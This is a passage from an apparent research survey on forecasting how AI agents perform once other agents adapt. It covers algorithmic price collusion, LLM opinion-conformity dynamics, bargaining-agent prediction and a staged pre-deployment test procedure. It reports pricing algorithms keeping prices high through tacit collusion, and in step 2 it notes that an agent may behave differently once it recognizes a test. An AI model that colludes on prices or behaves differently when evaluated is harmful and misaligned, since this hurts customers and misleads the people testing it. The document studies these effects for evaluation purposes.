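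In a 2020 draft of the study, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it and rose by 28 percent if both did. A later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, found that margins in three-station markets also rose only if all the stations adopted it. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024 (*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, 2025).

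Suppose two stations each make 8 cents a liter, and the first tries the software for a year. Its margin would stay the same, and its owner might conclude that the software has no effect. If the second station then adopted the software too, both would make about 10.2 cents. The first station's trial would have accurately measured the software's effect, but only against a rival that didn't use it.

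The rise could involve adaptation if the two programs gradually learned that undercutting each other is unprofitable. But programs with fixed rules could also produce it. If each matches any price cut within minutes, neither can win many customers by cutting, so both may keep prices high from the start. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, also notes that it is unclear how far the stations were using the same algorithm. The comparison of margins shows that the type of rival matters, but it can't show whether the programs learned or followed fixed rules.

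Researchers can at least control which algorithms compete in a simulation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) paired several learning algorithms for 250,000 rounds. Every algorithm kept adapting, but the pairings varied. Prices settled above the competitive level only when an algorithm called UCB faced a copy of itself. UCB tries options that might be profitable even when it has little evidence about them. Mixed pairs rarely kept prices high. A seller that tested UCB only against a copy would expect high prices, but would usually get lower ones if its competitors used other algorithms.

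People can also respond by no longer using the software. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use an algorithm that colludes (keeps prices high) when it plays against itself. Fewer participants used it as they gained experience, whether or not they could override its prices. Prices were higher at first when participants handed the decision over completely, but they fell in later games. Overall, the experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm raised prices. The researchers suggest that this may understate the danger, because firms that expect such software to be profitable would be more likely to adopt and keep it.

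The results of language models playing firms also depend heavily on their rivals. In Mammadli and colleagues' Cournot game, each firm's output lowers the price for both. Llama and Qwen models chose high output, while most Granite and Mistral models restricted theirs. Llama 3.3 70B scored 49 out of 100, and Granite 4.1 8B scored only 8. Restricting output is profitable if the rival does the same, so the Granite model would probably have done much better in a test population of similar models. These were single rounds, however, and a firm that can remember its rival's last move might behave differently.

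None of these studies observed language-model agents in an open market. The German stations come closest to a real population of deployed agents, but they used specialized software, and the evidence compares different kinds of rivals. To isolate adaptation, a trading platform could put the same agent into two groups of markets with identical rivals and let the rivals update in only one group. The difference in the agent's results between the groups would measure the effect of the rivals' adaptation.

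### Where behavior stayed stable

Agents sometimes still performed well with adaptive partners. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 89 percent of games when its partners could make every recipe, because it could lead and they would follow. Biswas and colleagues also tested a second game, in which two agents have to pick up the same piece of fruit at the same moment. The agent trained with adaptive partners scored 94 percent with fixed partners and 86 percent with adaptive ones, a drop of only 8 points. Scores for agents trained with fixed partners fell by 37 to 55 points.

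Some games also give an agent little reason to change its decision rule. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding what the item is worth is the best choice whatever the others do. Granite 4.1 3B bid this way in Mammadli and colleagues' experiment and had the highest score, ahead of models more than twenty times its size. Its rule would still be the right one if its opponents adapted, but its profit could change. If the item is worth $80 and the next-highest bid is $50, the agent makes $30. If another bidder starts offering $70, the agent makes $10 with the same bid. A developer could predict such an agent's bids correctly and still be wrong about its profit.

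The scores in Colonel Blotto were even more stable, with all ten models between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. Mammadli and colleagues found that the models all divided their troops more or less evenly, so they usually tied. The scores were stable because no model in the test tried to exploit an even split, so they might change if opponents adapted. With 30 troops and three battlefields, an opponent that expects 10 troops on each can win two of them by sending 15 to each and none to the third.

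Biswas and colleagues had 25 participants play the cooking game with the NestRL agent and with PACE. The teams completed 79.6 percent of games with the NestRL agent and 52 percent with PACE, close to the 82 and 56 percent the agents achieved with simulated adaptive partners. A test with fixed partners would have put PACE at about 95 percent. The adaptive partners therefore gave a much better estimate of PACE's performance with people, even though they were small neural networks that had learned from scripts.

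This was a small study of two agents in a game where both players want the same outcome, so a cook who adapts is trying to help. In bargaining, a buyer who learns a seller's threshold is trying to pay less. Biswas and colleagues left games with partly conflicting interests for future work, so it remains unclear whether results with simulated partners would predict a bargaining agent's results as well.

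## Can the shift be predicted before deployment?

A developer can sometimes predict, before releasing an agent, how it will fare once others respond to it. The main method is to measure how agents respond to different mixes of partners, then solve for the fixed point, the mix that stays the same after everyone has responded to it.

Suppose an agent picks option A with probability 0.2 + 0.5m when a share m of the agents it meets pick A. The developer can find this response function by placing the agent among scripted partners, varying how many of them pick A, and recording how often the agent does. In a population of only these agents, m has to equal 0.2 + 0.5m, so 40 percent of them pick A.

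Now suppose agents that always pick A replace a quarter of the population. If a share x of the remaining agents pick A, each of them meets a population in which 0.25 + 0.75x do. The fixed point is therefore

x = 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.75x)

which gives x = 0.52. Someone who ignored the feedback, and assumed that the others would keep picking A 40 percent of the time, would have forecast only 0.475.

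This calculation assumes that the response function stays the same. Suppose its slope rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the newcomers arrive, for example because the agents' owners edit their prompts. The answer is then 0.79, far from the forecast of 0.52, even if the developer measured the old slope perfectly. The method can handle new inputs only if the response function doesn't change, and McKay and Wolf's forecasts for monetary policy have the same limit.

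Small measurement errors matter too, because feedback magnifies them. If the slope were measured as 0.50 but were really 0.55, the share would be 0.57 instead of the predicted 0.52. The same size of error has a larger effect when the slope is steeper. If the slope were measured as 0.75 but were really 0.80, the share would be 1 instead of 0.89.

### A response law for language models

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used this method on nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as cats versus dogs and renewable energy versus fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw a shuffled list of every other agent's opinion and stated which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answer.

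The researchers measured the state of a group by m, the number of agents holding opinion A minus the number holding B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1, so here m = 0 means an even split. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability of choosing A closely followed one formula:

P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. Setting the group's opinion equal to the average response gives the fixed-point equation:

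m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Unlike the straight line in the first example, this curve can produce more than one stable outcome. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equation has three solutions, in which about 99, 40 and 3.5 percent of agents hold opinion A. The middle solution is unstable, so a large group that starts above 40 percent moves up to 99 and one that starts below moves down to 3.5, although the model leans towards A in both cases. To predict the outcome, the developer therefore has to know where the group starts as well as how its members respond.

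A second stable outcome exists only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning, h, is weak enough. At β = 2, h must be between about −0.27 and 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary on 20 randomly chosen opinion pairs for each model. They started groups with 95 percent of agents on the side the model leaned against, and ran each simulation ten times. The boundary correctly separated the pairs in which groups stayed on that side from those in which they returned to the model's preferred side.

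The result varied with both the model and the question. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents converged on renewable energy from every starting mix of opinions. On the choice between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex, they converged on self-identification from an even split. When only 10 percent of agents started out favoring self-identification, nearly every group ended up favoring classification by biological sex. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents converged on self-identification from every starting mix on the same question.

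This is good evidence that the fixed-point calculation works when its assumptions hold, but the experiment's design helps them hold. An agent in the group receives the same kind of list as in a separate test and forgets everything afterwards. Agents in a market remember earlier dealings, meet particular partners, and may run on different models.

The response law can also change with the size of the group. De Marzo's earlier work, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), found that β falls for most models once groups are large enough. Suppose a model with no leaning has a β of 1.2 in a group of 50 and 0.9 in a group of 500. The smaller group would settle with about 83 percent on one side, but the larger one would stay evenly split. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the decline to how models read long lists of opinions. A model that judged the proportions accurately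 would respond the same way to 30 out of 50 as to 300 out of 500. A developer can therefore treat β as structural when the mix of opinions changes, but not necessarily when the number of agents does.

Testing one agent alone can be misleading for a related reason. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to agree on one of two words. For one pair, a Llama agent on its own preferred one word, but groups of six or more preferred the other. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that, for one model, a probe of a single agent missed a group's average by 0.18. Calibration on ordinary group interaction forecast later group averages under other conditions to within 0.01.

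### When groups jump

A forecast that assumes a smooth response can fail completely if the population moves between a few discrete states. Cheng Qian's preregistered study *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* tested for a smooth response and did not find one. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment, which made it harder to adjust either to the results.

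Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward rose by g points per position, from zero at position 0 to 12g at position 12, and then declined. Only position 0 earned a separate bonus of γ points. Each copy also earned a point for choosing the same position as its neighbors. Qian ran every combination of three values of g and three values of γ eight times, for a total of 72 runs.

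The theory under test predicted that the group's average distance from position 0 would be proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. Doubling the bonus would then halve the distance. But the theory applies only if agents stay spread out, and they bunched together in every run. The highest variance was 4.85, below the minimum of 5.31 set in advance, and the median variance was zero. The experiment therefore did not find conditions in which the theory applies, which is a weaker result than a refutation.

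The groups mostly went where the larger payment was. In the three combinations where γ was greater than 12g, all 20 agents sat at position 0 in every measured round. In the other six, they usually gathered at or near position 12. When γ was 6 and 12g was 8.4, seven of eight runs under identical conditions ended near position 12 and one ended almost exactly at 0. A developer who compared the two payments would have predicted most of the runs correctly but could not have known which run would end at the position with the smaller payment.

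These jumps can occur even when each agent's response function is smooth. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula with β = 2, if a very large group has settled on opinion B, the share holding A rises only from 3.5 to about 12 percent as the model's leaning towards A increases from 0.10 to 0.26. At 0.27 the lower state disappears, and the share jumps to 99 percent. Someone who had measured individual responses and solved the equation could predict this jump, but anyone extrapolating from the group averages would miss it. Close to the boundary, chance events can make a real group switch early, so a forecast there should give a probability for each outcome.

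Qian's study tested only one model in one artificial environment, using groups of 20, with 18 rounds per run. The reward for matching neighbors probably encouraged bunching, and a market that rewards agents for being different might respond more smoothly. Still, the study shows that a developer shouldn't assume a smooth response without checking.

### Predicting someone else's agent

Developers can run thousands of tests on their own agent, but they usually can't test the agents it will deal with, whose prompts and software belong to other companies. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines how well one can predict an unfamiliar bargaining agent after watching it play a few games.

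They trained their predictor on 13 agents that used different language models but the same prompts. They then tested it on 91 agents that students built for a hackathon. These agents all used closely related Gemini models but differed in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules. This is a hard test because the new agents differed from each other in ways the training agents did not.

The predictor represents each decision as a table row containing the state of the game, past offers and a numerical summary of the conversation. A small language model also reads the game so far, and the predictor uses the model's internal activations instead of its answer. To adapt to a new agent, the predictor receives up to 16 of that agent's earlier games alongside the data from the original 13 agents.

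In one of the two types of game, the agents divided a sum of money. The researchers measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance of acceptance to an offer the agent accepted than to one it refused, where guessing would score 50 percent. The best version scored 67 percent with no games from the new agent and 83 percent with 16. A larger language model asked to predict the decision directly, with the same 16 games, scored 77 percent. Predictions of the agent's own next offer were typically off by $473 on a $10,000 split.

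This is impressive for so little data, but it doesn't yet forecast how a market will settle. The score measures only whether the predictor ranks offers correctly, while a fixed-point calculation needs accurate probabilities. Shapira and colleagues also counted each version a team submitted as a separate agent, so they did not test whether old games still predict an agent after its owner has edited it. They note that their games simplify commerce and that the method needs data from a relevant set of earlier agents.

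Watching ordinary games also leaves some responses unobserved. In the bargaining example, if every partner offers 50, nobody learns how the agent would respond to 30. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran into this problem with agents that divided 100 points. Each model made and answered its own offers, and seven of the nine models never received an offer in the range that would have distinguished between two explanations of their behavior.

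He solved it with a fixed schedule of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, each repeated 20 times, which he ran under two payoff rules. Under the usual rule, an agent that refuses gets nothing, so it does best by accepting any offer. Under the other, refusing earns 40 points, so the agent should turn down anything lower. In Lucas's notation, this measures θ(λ) at two values of λ instead of one.

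Of the 12 models, only R1-Distill put its threshold where the second rule required. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was also the only model trained specifically for reasoning.

| Model | Threshold when refusing pays 0 | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
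| Qwen3-8B | None, accepted everything | None, accepted everything |

Qwen3-32B's new threshold was close to the level at which people are usually said to start refusing low offers, so the threshold may have come from descriptions of the human experiments in the model's training data. The model accepted offers of 33 and 37 when it could have had 40.

Lucas's method calculates new behavior from people's objectives. An analyst who applied it here, assuming that these agents maximize their points, would have predicted the new threshold correctly for only one model in 12. Assuming that thresholds stay fixed would also have given poor predictions. For most of these models, the only reliable way to find the new threshold was to measure it.

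But the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results are not evidence about frontier models. The success of the one reasoning model is very weak evidence that stronger agents follow incentives more closely, which would make Lucas's method more useful.

Even a carefully measured response may depend on details that seem irrelevant. In a separate game in the same study, listing the two actions in the opposite order, with the same words and payoffs, reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A developer who measures a response function with one prompt layout and deploys the agent with another may be using the wrong function from the start.

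### Simulations with adapting agents

If measuring every possible change is impractical, a developer can instead simulate how the agents adapt. This allows their decision rules to change, but something else must still stay constant.

In the tax simulation that Evans and colleagues built with ADAGE, households adjust their work and saving when tax rates change, but their preferences stay the same. One formula determines how much every household values consumption, another determines how much it dislikes work, and a third determines wages. These are the simulation's structural parameters. If higher taxes changed how much people disliked working, or led them to hide income, the simulation would not capture it.

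In another of their simulations, a dealer buys and sells an asset and seeks both profit and market share. Evans and colleagues trained one decision rule that takes the weight on each goal as an input. The rule closely reproduced the behavior of five dealers that had each trained with a single weighting. A developer could use the same approach to train an agent for a range of conditions, but not for conditions outside that range. But the dealer's customers follow fixed rules, and the asset's price moves independently of their trades. The simulation therefore can't predict what would happen if customers learned to wait for a better price.

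*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as the adapting agents. A hundred copies of Llama 3.1 8B play workers who decide how many hours to work, and another copy acts as a planner that sets income tax rates. The paper points out that a standard formula for the best tax rates assumes a fixed response of income to taxes, although the response changes when the rates do. This is the Lucas critique applied to tax design, and letting the workers adjust is a sensible answer to it.

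Their simulation still makes strong assumptions. Each worker's skill and the formula for its well-being stay fixed throughout a run. The prompts also guide how workers learn. One example tells a worker that reducing its hours lowered its well-being, so it should work more. A real worker, or an AI agent with different software, might draw another conclusion from the same experience, which could change both the speed of adjustment and the final result.

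In one version, the workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner. Karten and colleagues claim that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve along with the economy. I think voting gives no extra reason to believe that the workers respond as real ones would, although it does make the policy respond to them.

The simulation is more useful on timing. Workers took about 120 steps to finish adjusting to a new tax schedule. When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62 percent of the best attainable welfare, compared with 90 percent when it waited 128 steps between changes. A planner that changes taxes too soon learns from behavior that is still adjusting, as does a developer who tests an agent before its partners have adapted.

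A developer can use either simulation to see which outcomes follow from a set of assumptions, and can vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. To show that the simulations predict deployment, someone would have to record a forecast, change the conditions in a real population, and compare the forecast with the result. Evans and colleagues fitted one simulation to prices from a completed experiment with human participants, cutting the average error from 0.013 to 0.005, but this fit doesn't test whether the simulation can predict what would happen under different rules.

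### A test procedure

No single method covers new inputs, changed rules and mutual adjustment, so a developer has to combine several. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources, since they can rule out an agent before the more demanding ones begin.

1. **Vary the population.** Run the agent among several mixes of partners instead of one. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), changing the relative size of two groups shifted the opinions of Llama agents but barely moved those of Gemma agents, so this step can show whether a model is sensitive to its company at all. It can't reveal responses to behavior that none of the partners shows. Testing five mixes costs about five times as much as testing one.

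2. **Probe conditions that the agent hasn't met.** Use a fixed schedule of offers, and repeat it with different payoffs, prompt layouts and histories. It takes about 100 trials to estimate an acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points, so nine offers under two payoff rules and two layouts would need 3,600 short games. Scripted partners keep these cheap. The schedule shows how the agent would respond to a given offer but not which offers it will receive, and an agent that recognizes the test may behave differently in use.

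3. **Let the others respond.** Give the partners a goal and time to learn, then record how the agent does once they stop improving. Next, let the agent's owner react, and repeat. This can reveal weaknesses that partners will exploit, as well as adjustments that never settle. A failed search doesn't prove that an agent is safe, because a better partner might have succeeded. The test can also be too pessimistic, since real partners may not use everything they learn. This is often the most expensive step before release, because partners may need thousands of games to learn and have to start again whenever the agent changes.

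4. **Hold out some populations.** Keep a few groups of partners away from everyone who develops the agent, and use them only for the final test. This approach owes much to Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, which scores agents among background populations that they did not meet in training. It can detect an agent that has merely learned to handle its training partners. It can't represent kinds of partner that nobody thought to include, and a held-out group loses its value once developers start making changes to improve the score on it. Someone also has to build the partners. The hackathon behind Shapira and colleagues' 91 agents involved 34 teams competing for a $2,000 prize, which is cheap only if one doesn't count the teams' time.

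5. **Release in stages.** Put the agent into a random selection of separate markets and compare them with the rest. This is the first step that includes real partners and their owners. Its main weakness is that effects may appear only when the agent becomes common, as with the German gas stations whose margins rose only after their rivals adopted pricing software too. Small releases are also hard to read. In the example at the start of this section, newcomers that always pick A raise the share among the other agents from 40 to 43 percent if they make up a twentieth of the population. Reliably detecting that change takes roughly 4,700 independent decisions in each group of markets, compared with about 270 when the newcomers make up a quarter. Besides the delay, real customers bear the cost of any failure.

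6. **Measure again.** Repeat the schedule from step 2 on the deployed agent, with its current prompt and saved history, after its partners have had time to adapt. This is how a developer would discover that a slope had risen from 0.5 to 0.7 and that the old forecast no longer applied. Waiting too long leaves the agent running on an outdated forecast. The probes themselves are cheap, but the developer has to keep paying for them whenever the model, its software or the mix of partners changes substantially.
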